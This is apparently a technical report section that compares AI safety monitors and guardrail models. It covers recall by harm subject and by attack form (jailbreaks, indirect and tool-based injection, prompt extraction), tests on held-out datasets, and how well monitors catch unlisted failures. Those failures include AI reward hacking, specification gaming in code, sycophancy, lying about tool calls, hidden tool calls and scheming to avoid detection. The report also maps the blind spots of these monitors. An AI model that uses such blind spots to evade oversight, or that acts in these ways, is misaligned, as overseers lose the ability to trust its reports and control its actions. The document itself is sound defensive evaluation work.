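*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) sorts abusive messages by whether they target a particular person or a whole group, and separately by whether the abuse is explicit or implicit. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares public datasets and finds that their creators often defined equivalent concepts differently, which made many of the datasets incompatible. A developer who pools such datasets may train a monitor on contradictory labels.

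In this invented example, each cell shows a monitor's recall on the same number of requests:

| Subject | Plain request | Jailbreak | Hidden in a document | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 96% | 84% | 30% | 70% |
| Weapons | 94% | 88% | 28% | 70% |
| Fraud | 95% | 83% | 32% | 70% |
| Average | 95% | 85% | 30% | 70% |

Sorting the results by form of attack shows that the monitor misses 70% of hidden instructions. An evaluator who sorts only by subject would not find this weakness, because the detection rate is 70% for every subject.

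Averages by subject and by attack can hide a gap even when both are reported. Suppose a monitor is tested on three subjects and three attacks, and it catches 90% of requests in six of the nine combinations but only 10% in the other three. If each subject and each attack has exactly one of these weak combinations, the average for every subject and every attack is about 63%.

The 15 GuardZoo categories and three forms make 45 combinations to test. Ruling out a 10% miss rate in each combination takes at least 29 cases, or 1,305 in total, and the monitor must catch all of them.

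### Recall by subject

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, compares 14 open models by subject. It tests them on 79,331 texts from four public datasets and sorts the harmful texts into eight categories. The table shows the average recall of all 14 models and the results for three of them: Qwen Guard from Alibaba, Llama Guard 4 from Meta, and EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language. The false-alarm rates in the last row were calculated from the reported precision and recall.

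| Category | Texts | Average of 14 | Qwen Guard | Llama Guard 4 | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 173 | 78% | 98% | 82% | 42% |
| Violence | 6,703 | 71% | 98% | 81% | 19% |
| Hate speech | 13,697 | 62% | 89% | 33% | 48% |
| Sexual content | 11,084 | 59% | 89% | 30% | 78% |
| Health misinformation | 591 | 57% | 82% | 57% | 22% |
| Harassment | 23,345 | 54% | 78% | 19% | 90% |
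| Profanity | 5,600 | 51% | 76% | 12% | 92% |
| Threats | 17,187 | 43% | 73% | 21% | 44% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 35,938 | – | 46% | 11% | 36% |

The category counts add up to 78,380 although only 43,393 texts were harmful, so many texts probably belong to several categories.

Recall figures within a column are comparable because each model used one threshold and was tested on one set of harmless texts. Llama Guard 4 caught about four in five texts on self-harm and violence but only about a third of hate speech. Its policy does not cover profanity, so its low score there is not a fault. The policy does cover hate speech and sexual content, and ShieldGemma, a smaller model from Google, did much better on both. It caught 65% of hate speech and 64% of sexual content while flagging 12% of the harmless texts, almost the same false-alarm rate as Llama Guard 4. The two models had different training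 data, so this is not a matched-detector test, but it suggests that the texts contain a signal Llama Guard 4 misses.

Comparisons between columns are less fair. Qwen Guard has the highest overall recall, 84%, but flagged nearly half of the harmless texts. It can also label a text "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as an alarm. Counting it as harmless would have lowered recall to 47% and the false-alarm rate to about 7%.

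The rarest category in the test had the highest average recall, but the ranking of categories by recall may depend largely on where the texts came from. All the self-harm texts came from BeaverTails, a dataset with human labels. Most of the threats and profanity came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. The researchers labelled its texts harmful if an automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5. Llama Guard 4 caught 63% of harmful texts from BeaverTails and 22% of those from RealToxicityPrompts. When the researchers raised the cutoff for a harmful label to 0.7, Llama Guard 4's overall recall rose from 33% to 50%. Many of the texts it had missed were therefore borderline.

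The narrow monitors in the comparison had mixed results. MetaHateBERT, which detects only hate speech, caught 20% of it at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. It has 110 million parameters, far fewer than ShieldGemma. EthicalEye had the highest recall of all 14 models on harassment and profanity. WildGuard, a general guardrail model with a similar false-alarm rate of about 33%, caught 70% of harassment and 56% of profanity. Narrow training seems to have helped EthicalEye on its own subject, though its training data may also resemble RealToxicityPrompts more closely.

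*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail models on subjects that most moderation datasets leave out. Its dataset draws on more than 150 policies from areas such as finance, law, education and human resources, and has over 100,000 examples, written by language models, that break or comply with specific rules. All 19 models had lower recall on violations in code generation, such as insecure or biased code, than on cybersecurity threats. Llama Guard 3 caught 70% of the cybersecurity violations and 7.5% of those in code generation, while WildGuard caught 86% and 50%.

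Gaps also appeared within a single platform's rules. On categories drawn from Instagram's policies, the models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Many of these models probably had little or no training on identity misrepresentation, which would make it an absent type rather than a blind spot.

Four successive versions of Llama Guard give a rough idea of what happens when developers add subjects to a pooled monitor. Average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and then fell to 0.734. Kang and colleagues see a trade-off between broad coverage and performance on common categories. But the drop is small next to the gains, and the added subjects may not have caused it, because Meta also changed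 the underlying language model between versions.

### Subjects outside a monitor's policy

A monitor's documentation can explain some of its misses. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guardrail models on about 1,200 texts from six benchmarks, half of them harmful. Averaged over the benchmarks, the results were:

| Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% |
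| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 3.8% |

ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm. BeaverTails includes 14, and ShieldGemma missed most of its harmful items. An operator who needs the other types covered should assume that ShieldGemma doesn't cover them, and either choose a monitor with a broader policy or add another one. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

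Broad pooled training can work well across subjects. Ovalle and colleagues tested their own classifier, Iris Content Guard, at a 5% false-alarm rate. They counted a harmful text as caught only if the score for its own category passed the threshold. Even by this strict count, Iris Content Guard caught more than the best of eight alternatives in 9 of 14 categories of requests and 13 of 14 categories of responses. Some leads were small, such as on self-harm requests, where it caught 69 of 93 and the best alternative caught 64.

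Open guardrail models may do badly on biological threats, which are rare and severe. The only test here comes from a blog post by LatchBio, a biology software company. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* ran six models on 33 threatening tasks and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 flagged 76% of the threats but also 55% of the routine work, a difference that could be due to chance with so few tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron flagged 9% of the threats and 12% of the routine work.

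Llama Guard 4 also seldom put the threats in the right category. LatchBio ran every task three times, and the model applied its weapons category 34 times to routine research and three times to threats. When it flagged a threat, the category was usually misuse of a code tool. An operator who relied on the weapons category alone would have missed nearly all the threats.

These results do not establish a blind spot. According to LatchBio, Llama Guard 4 is the only one of the six whose policy explicitly mentions biological weapons. Some tasks also required the monitor to understand long genetic sequences, which may be beyond any model of this size. Testing a matched detector for biological threats on many more tasks would help settle the question.

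### Recall by form of attack

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared several monitors on different forms of attack. Llama Guard's training focuses on harmful subjects, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. The third monitor is an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt asking it to judge the input. The fourth is a linear probe that Fomin trained on the activations of the same model, using a mixture of all the forms:

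| Form of attack | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompted Llama | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreak | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injection | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Injection through an agent's tools | – | – | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempt to extract hidden information | 15.2% | 100.0% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
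| Harmless inputs flagged | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard caught nearly all the plain requests and less than a third of the jailbreaks. If the jailbreaks asked for things that its policy forbids, it missed them because of their form, even though it covers their subjects. Injections and extraction attempts differ because they need not involve a harmful subject. The dashes mark attacks that the two Meta monitors could not examine, because neither accepts descriptions of an agent's tools as input.

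The figures also allow a rough comparison between a pooled monitor and a bank of two typed ones. If the bank consists of Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2, its false-alarm rate is at most 3.4%, slightly below the probe's. Its recall on each form is at least that of the better monitor and at most the sum of the two:

| Form of attack | Bank of two | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 97–100% | 65% |
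| Jailbreak | 49–77% | 60% |
| Indirect injection | 37–65% | 53% |
| Attempt to extract hidden information | 100% | 69% |

The bank is clearly better on two forms, and the results on the other two are too close to show which is better. Only the probe can detect attacks through an agent's tools. The probe's test was also harder, because Fomin scored it only on datasets it was not trained on, whereas Meta may have trained its monitors on some of these datasets or similar ones.

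Developers may change the attack types a monitor labels as well as the monitor itself, as Meta did with Prompt Guard. The first version had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta report, gives that version's recall as 97.5% on jailbreaks at a 3.9% false-alarm rate, and 71.4% on indirect injections at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Prompt Guard 2 has a single "malicious" label for text that explicitly tries to override a model's instructions. According to its model card, Meta dropped the injection label because detecting any text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions was too broad a goal to be useful. The change therefore narrowed the target rather than just merging two types. Fomin's lower figures for Prompt Guard 2 cannot show whether the change reduced recall, because they come from different test data and a much stricter threshold.

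### When form and subject interact

The same attack can work better on some subjects than on others. Kang and colleagues took violations that five leading guardrail models had all caught and altered them with several families of attack. WildGuard then missed 4% of the violations in finance and law, but 36% of those involving the EU's data protection law. Aegis missed 42% in finance and 89% in education. The differences between models were even larger, with WildGuard missing 20% of the altered violations on average and IBM's Granite Guardian missing 93%.

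Severity seems to matter too. Among violations of the EU's AI Act, the attacks hardly ever worked on WildGuard for practices the Act bans outright, and worked more often for practices it regulates less strictly. Kang and colleagues suggest that the banned practices are easier to recognise. Developers may also have collected more training examples of them.

Medicine may be another subject where disguise matters a great deal. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of harmful medical queries, with almost no false alarms. The paper attributes the low recall mainly to heavily disguised queries. To confirm this, an evaluator would need to compare plain and disguised versions of the same queries at the same threshold.

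Probes also have trouble with changes in how a request is presented. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested activation monitors on 15 models, using harmful and harmless requests that they had reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreaks. One of the monitors, Latent Guard, reads activations at the end of the user's request. In all 15 models, a simple word-frequency classifier ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more reliably than Latent Guard did.

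Reading the activations just before the reply worked better. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. But its scores closely followed whether each model refused, so a disguise that gets the model to answer will probably lower the monitor's score too. Mishra and colleagues also found that part of the apparent gain came from refusals that their automatic labels had counted as answers.

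### Unfamiliar prompts

Published tests may overstate a monitor's recall if it was trained on the test prompts or similar ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, covering 21 categories. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

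Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only ten of the new ones were. A monitor that rarely raises an alarm does well on the first set and badly on the second, even if its recall never changes. Young's totals make it possible to estimate recall on the harmful prompts alone. The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless prompts:

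| Monitor | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The two strongest models did lose more than 40 points of recall. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost little or none, so nearly all of its apparent decline came from the mixture of prompts.

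The miss rate also varied by form of attack. Across all ten models, it was 8–24% on categories from JailbreakBench, a public set whose harmful requests are mostly plain, and about 45% on jailbreaks that people shared online. It was 74% on new requests presented as research and 87% on those presented as ordinary business. Young wrote the new requests, with only 47 of the research kind and 28 of the business kind.

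Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to a system). A company's staff might well ask this for good reasons, and a monitor given only the question has little reason to flag it. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may have had more information about the purpose of the prompts than the monitors were given.

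### Holding out whole datasets

Testing a monitor on a random train-test split of a prompt collection does not show how it handles unfamiliar sources. Fomin's collection contains 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, six of which consist entirely of attacks and five entirely of harmless text. A classifier can score well on such data by recognising each dataset's format. A separate classifier using the same kind of activations identified a prompt's source 89% of the time.

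Fomin therefore used a leave-one-dataset-out test, which works as follows:

1. Remove one dataset from the collection.
2. Train the monitor on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for every dataset and combine the results.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the data were split at random and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. For probes on three other language models, the same change lowered AUROC from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

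Results on individual datasets differed much more than the averages did. At the default threshold, the probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Different definitions of harm may explain part of this gap. According to Harsh and colleagues, 100 of the 400 HarmBench requests concern copyright, and a probe trained on other datasets may never have learned to treat these as harmful. Results also depended on the underlying model. In one dataset of attacks on agents, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 99% of the attacks, while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

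False alarms also varied by dataset. The probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless questions in one dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another. An operator who sets a threshold using the first dataset would far exceed a 1% limit on false alarms in the second.

Fomin tried seven ways to reduce the gap, including balancing the classes and giving some examples more weight. Their effects on average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. Reweighting only changes how much each of a developer's existing sources counts in training, so it may do little for a source that is missing.

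Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified a prompt's source gave the worst result, raising accuracy on one dataset by 21 points but lowering it on another by 34. The probe evidently used some of the same directions to recognise sources and attacks. However, removing the individual features that Fomin identified as shortcuts barely changed AUROC, so these features alone do not explain the gap.

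*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a smaller test that withheld three types of attack from training instead of whole datasets. The detector's accuracy was 100% on a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to the withheld types. In the random split, 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, so the 100% score is weak evidence of how well the detector handled even the familiar types.

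### General language models against dedicated products

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation CeSIA, describes BELLS, a benchmark that sorts requests by harmfulness and form. The researchers wrote 990 plain prompts on 11 subjects, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and used three families of jailbreak to make more than 5,000 disguised versions. Half of a monitor's score depends on how rarely it flags plain harmless prompts, a quarter on its recall on plain harmful prompts, and a quarter on its recall on disguised ones.

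General language models given a one-sentence instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign scored higher than all the dedicated products the researchers ranked. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware and weapons of mass destruction. Some products flagged jailbreak templates even when the question inside was harmless. LLM Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none that used simple encodings.

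The researchers conclude that detecting misuse takes general ability, and that developers should build monitors from strong general models. This favours broad monitors, because a general model can use what it knows about chemistry, fraud and medicine without labelled failures of each type. That is especially useful for a type with only ten examples.

But "dedicated" in this comparison means that a company built the product for moderation or security, not that it is a typed monitor for one subject. Several of the products look for jailbreaks or injections, so in this report's terms their type is a form of attack. A jailbreak detector is working within its scope when it ignores a plain question about bombs or flags a jailbreak template around a harmless question. The researchers tested these products on all kinds of misuse because an operator needs protection against all of them. That is a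 fair test of a product used alone, but BELLS did not test a bank that combines a jailbreak detector with a monitor for harmful subjects.

The tests also date from January and February 2025, and later comparisons are less favourable to general models. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives accuracy on an internal test that involves several moderation policies:

| Model | Kind | Accuracy |
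|---|---|---|
| Internal safety reasoner | Dedicated | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Dedicated | 46.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | General | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 32.5% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth models, because OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by training gpt-oss further for moderation. That training added almost 14 points. The resulting model can still cover many types, because it applies whatever policy the operator writes, so dedicated training does not require a separate monitor for each type.

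Hu's comparison supports the same conclusion. Six general models missed an average of 18% of harmful texts and flagged 33% of harmless ones. WildGuard and Aegis did better on both measures. But the general models were small, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The wording of the prompt can also drastically change a general model's results. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", one model's miss rate on a benchmark of moral judgements fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Fomin tried four prompts for Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of indirect injections, and recall ranged from 11% at a 1.4% false-alarm rate to 93% at 18.9%. The model gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so an operator who could tolerate at most 5% false alarms had no threshold to adjust and would have had to search for another wording.

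## Do monitors trained on known failures catch unlisted ones?

An unlisted type is a type of failure that appears in neither a monitor's training data nor its instructions. Developers who have ten examples of a rare type can collect more, give them more weight, or train a separate monitor with its own threshold, but they can do none of this for a type nobody has thought of. Splitting a pooled monitor into one monitor per type may therefore help with rare types, but it cannot by itself help with unlisted ones.

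Whether a monitor catches an unlisted failure type depends on how that type changes the measurements the monitor uses. In the earlier example with three measurements, suppose a fourth type, D, first appears after training. If D raises x₁ by 4, as type A does, any detector that catches A catches D equally well. If D instead raises a fourth measurement that no detector uses, the linear probe, the likelihood ratio and a bank of typed monitors all flag about 1% of D failures, the same rate as for harmless inputs.

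Some developers expect a monitor trained on many types of failure to recognise new ones. Researchers can test this by leaving some types out of the training data.

### Training without examples of gaming

AutoMonitor-Bench, the test set from Yang and colleagues, contains 3,010 cases. Half are failures, and each is paired with a harmless response to the same kind of task. The cases fall into three groups:

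- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases) include harmful answers and code with security flaws.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases) covers models that switch to a wrong answer after a misleading cue, such as a user who claims to be certain of it. The researchers kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the cue.
- Specification gaming (876 cases) covers models that exploit a loophole in how a task is checked. In one example, the request mentions that nobody will verify the references, and the model invents them. Two reviewers had to agree that each response was gaming.

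The researchers prompted 22 models, 12 proprietary and 10 open, to act as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed fewer failures tended to raise more false alarms. When they also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdicts, its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 153,581 examples of safety violations, sycophancy and harmless behaviour. None of the examples involved specification gaming. They also trained versions on single parts of this data. Each cell shows the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate:

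| Training data | Safety violations in code | Gaming in code | Gaming in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 29% | 49% / 35% | 33% / 11% |
| Safety violations in code | 0% / 3% | 86% / 6% | 47% / 0% |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 21% / 67% | 7% / 89% | 1% / 64% |
| All 153,581 examples | 0% / 2% | 70% / 7% | 35% / 2% |

After training on safety violations in code, the monitor missed none of them, but it missed 86% of gaming in code. A program that games its tests by returning memorised answers may contain no security flaw. In the monitor's training examples, code without a flaw was always harmless, so the monitor probably learned to treat such code as fine.

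The broad monitor probably failed for the same reason. It trained on many more examples, but all its examples of bad code still involved safety violations. The sycophancy examples came from questions and reasoning problems and taught it little about cheating in a program.

Training on sycophancy in question answering lowered miss rates on nearly everything, but false-alarm rates were between 64% and 93% across the six parts of the test. Even on the failure type it was trained on, the monitor flagged 66% of harmless cases, so it had mostly learned to flag cases whether or not they were harmful, possibly because the training data, unlike the test data, was not required to include a harmless counterpart for every failure.

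### Worse detection or fewer alarms

The broad monitor missed 70% of gaming in code with a 7% false-alarm rate, while the untrained model missed 49% with a 35% false-alarm rate. To match the false-alarm rates, an operator could flag a random 30% of the cases that the broad monitor left unflagged. Together, the monitor and the random alarms would flag 35% of harmless cases and catch 51% of gaming, the same as the untrained model. Broad training may therefore mainly have made the model more reluctant to raise an alarm, and the higher miss rate does not show that the model became worse at distinguishing gaming from harmless code.

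For the monitor trained only on safety violations in code, the same calculation gives a recall of 41%, so it may really have become worse at detecting gaming. But lowering its threshold would probably work better than adding random alarms.

Broad training helped on gaming in question answering. The false-alarm rate fell from 11% to 2%, while the miss rate rose only slightly, from 33% to 35%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model. After they trained it on all the data, its miss rate on gaming in code rose from 43% to 78%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 47% to 1%.

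An operator would still have trouble noticing the problem. The broad monitor caught every safety violation in code with almost no false alarms, so the operator would see no reason in those results to lower the threshold. Choosing a better threshold for gaming requires examples of gaming, which the operator doesn't have if gaming is unlisted.

### The untrained model as a second opinion

As a precaution, operators could keep running the untrained model next to the trained one. If either could raise an alarm, the pair would catch between 51% and 81% of gaming in code, depending on how much their catches overlap. The false-alarm rate would be between 35% and 42%, which is too high for most operators. It would be less work to have people review a sample of the cases that only the untrained model flagged. Training changed the verdict on these cases from "bad" to "fine", so an unlisted type of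 failure that the trained monitor overlooks is more likely to turn up there than in ordinary traffic.

Stronger evidence for keeping an untrained model comes from tests that don't depend on a threshold. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined 11 public datasets on reward hacking, in which a model satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five of six sources at a time and tested it on the sixth:

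| Source left out | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training helped on five sources but did considerable harm on one, School of Reward Hacks, which consists of short tasks that name an exploitable measure of success, such as the number of positive words in a recommendation letter. The other sources included some of the same kinds of cheating, so training on a type of cheating does not guarantee that a monitor will recognise it in a new setting. Training also made the model much more confident in some of its errors, which makes them harder to correct by moving the threshold.

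Changing the format had a larger effect. Training on multiple-choice questions raised AUROC on those questions from 0.587 to 0.999, but lowered it on free-text responses from 0.783 to 0.492. Training on free text had a similar effect in the other direction. The multiple-choice questions also tested a different behaviour, sycophancy, so format may not be the only cause.

The second opinion can come from a different model. Without any extra training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had an average AUROC of 0.951 on the six sources, compared with 0.895 for the trained Qwen model. But the four best untrained models tested on all six sources had lower recall on MALT and TRACE, which contain long records of agents using tools. Their recall there was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other sources.

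### Seven types left out on purpose

Commercial guardrail models have been trained on so much safety data that outsiders can rarely tell which types of failure are new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

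The training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers took prompts from a public collection, had a language model write responses with different levels of harmful intent, and had another model score the harm. Seven types of failure appear only in the test sets:

- jailbreaks
- lying about tool calls, such as claiming that a failed call succeeded
- hidden tool calls, such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone else
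- insecure code
- scheming, in which the model's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy
- controlling responses, which subtly push users towards actions that harm them.

Feng and colleagues had a language model search a sample of the training data to check that these types were missing from it. The model flagged matches in 7.8% of conversations for controlling responses and at most 2.9% for each of the other types. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's errors.

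Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless conversations like those in the training set. A monitor based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar failures but only 31.3% of unlisted ones, averaged over the seven types. It caught 82.7% of controlling responses, which are harmful advice much like the unsafe training examples, but none of the insecure code.

### Adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs

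Feng and colleagues tried to close this gap by also measuring how unfamiliar a conversation was. They tested several methods, and two worked best.

The first uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers trained a language model on the safe conversations in the training set, then measured how poorly it predicted the tokens of a new conversation on average. This works well for extreme sycophancy, which is full of unexpected flattery, but badly when a model lies about a tool call, because the few unusual tokens barely change the average.

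The second uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the safe training conversations through the trained monitor and record the final layer's activations at the last token.
2. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
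3. For a new conversation with activations x, calculate the distance √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For a single activation, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several, it also accounts for how they usually vary together. If two activations normally rise together, a conversation in which one rises and the other falls has a large distance even if neither value is unusual by itself.

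The researchers then combined the scores:

combined score = monitor's score + λ × unfamiliarity score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, so the choice required no examples of unlisted types. These are the recall figures for Gemma 2 9B:

| Failure type | Monitor alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
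| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The researchers' own averages, 38.8% for the monitor alone and 45.7% with both detectors, are higher because they include familiar failures.

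Together, the two detectors raised average recall by about 8 percentage points, with the largest gain on jailbreaks. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors did slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter monitor with neither. But on the largest Gemma model, adding both detectors raised average recall by less than half a percentage point.

The distance detector also missed the three types that the monitor almost completely missed. It can only use differences preserved in the monitor's activations, and a model trained to separate safe from unsafe advice may discard details that matter in code. *Position*, a paper on Capital One's research site, makes the same objection to such detectors in general and gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that may confidently misclassify an airplane.

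### The cost in false alarms

An unfamiliar conversation may be harmless. This is one reason Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that looking for unfamiliar inputs is a poor basis for designing monitors.

Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms on 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The monitor alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the distance detector. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance detector reduced the 98.4% rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

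Adding twenty examples takes little effort, but the 7.6% false-alarm rate on Swahili inputs is still far above the intended 1%. Suppose 1% of the 99,000 harmless inputs in the earlier example are in Swahili. The distance detector would produce about 1,950 false alarms in total, nearly twice the intended 990. Adding the 20 examples would reduce the total to about 1,055. The operator also has to notice each new kind of harmless input and check it before adding examples, and until then almost every input of that kind will set off an alarm.

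### Does a broad monitor cover the unforeseen?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Different types of failure share features that a monitor can detect.
2. Training on more types makes a monitor rely on these shared features instead of the peculiarities of each type.
3. Unlisted types have the same features.
4. The features raise an unlisted failure's score above a threshold that the operator can afford.

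There is good evidence that some types of failure share features, including types missing from the training data. The FIBS probes detected sabotage after training on many kinds of falsehood. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) removed four randomly chosen subjects from the training data of a small guardrail model. F1 hardly changed on disinformation, fraud and violence, but fell from 87.3% to 62.2% on copyright violations. The remaining data included misinformation and toxic language, which resemble some of the removed subjects, but probably little that resembles a request to reproduce a book. Insecure code in MOOD and gaming in code in AutoMonitor-Bench also had too little in common with the training data.

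To test whether variety itself helps, Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the same additional data. For each type, they trained six monitors on the original data plus one of the other six types, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. They also trained one broad monitor on the original data plus all six. Neither the bank nor the broad monitor had seen the type used in the test:

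| Unlisted type | Original monitor | Bank of six | Broad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Lying about tool calls | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

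The broad monitor did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls, and about the same or worse on most other types. It did better on scheming with all six underlying models tested. But across all types and models, it had higher recall in only 19 of 42 comparisons. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

The comparison put the broad monitor at a disadvantage because each monitor in the bank had its own 1% false-alarm rate. The bank as a whole could flag up to 6% of familiar harmless conversations, while the broad monitor flagged 1%. At equal false-alarm rates, the broad monitor would probably have outperformed the bank more often. The extra data raised the broad monitor's average recall by 20 points over the original monitor, compared with 8 points from the two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Some of the 20-point gain came from similar failure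 types, since training on one kind of deception about tool calls helps with the other.

The premise about thresholds is the least reliable. On gaming in code, the broad monitor from Yang and colleagues distinguished failures from harmless cases at least as well as the untrained model, but it missed 70% of the failures at its working threshold. Shared features are of little use to an operator if most unlisted failures still score just below the alarm threshold.

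Training on many types of failure therefore helps a monitor catch new types that resemble known ones, at least as well as a bank of separate monitors trained on the same data. When a type had little in common with the others, only adding examples of it reliably helped in these experiments. The monitors in MOOD caught almost no insecure code, even after training on six other types. Yang and colleagues drew their insecure code from the same source, and their model caught almost all of it after training on such examples, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

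## Anomaly detection: treating every failure as a departure from normal

An anomaly detector flags inputs that differ from harmless cases, so it treats all failure types, listed or not, as one category, "abnormal". Banks use such detectors to find money laundering, and network operators use them to find intruders. In MOOD, Feng and colleagues added two anomaly detectors to a monitor trained on known failures. Anomaly detectors have blind spots too, since they miss failures that look normal in the features they measure.

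### Distance from the average harmless input

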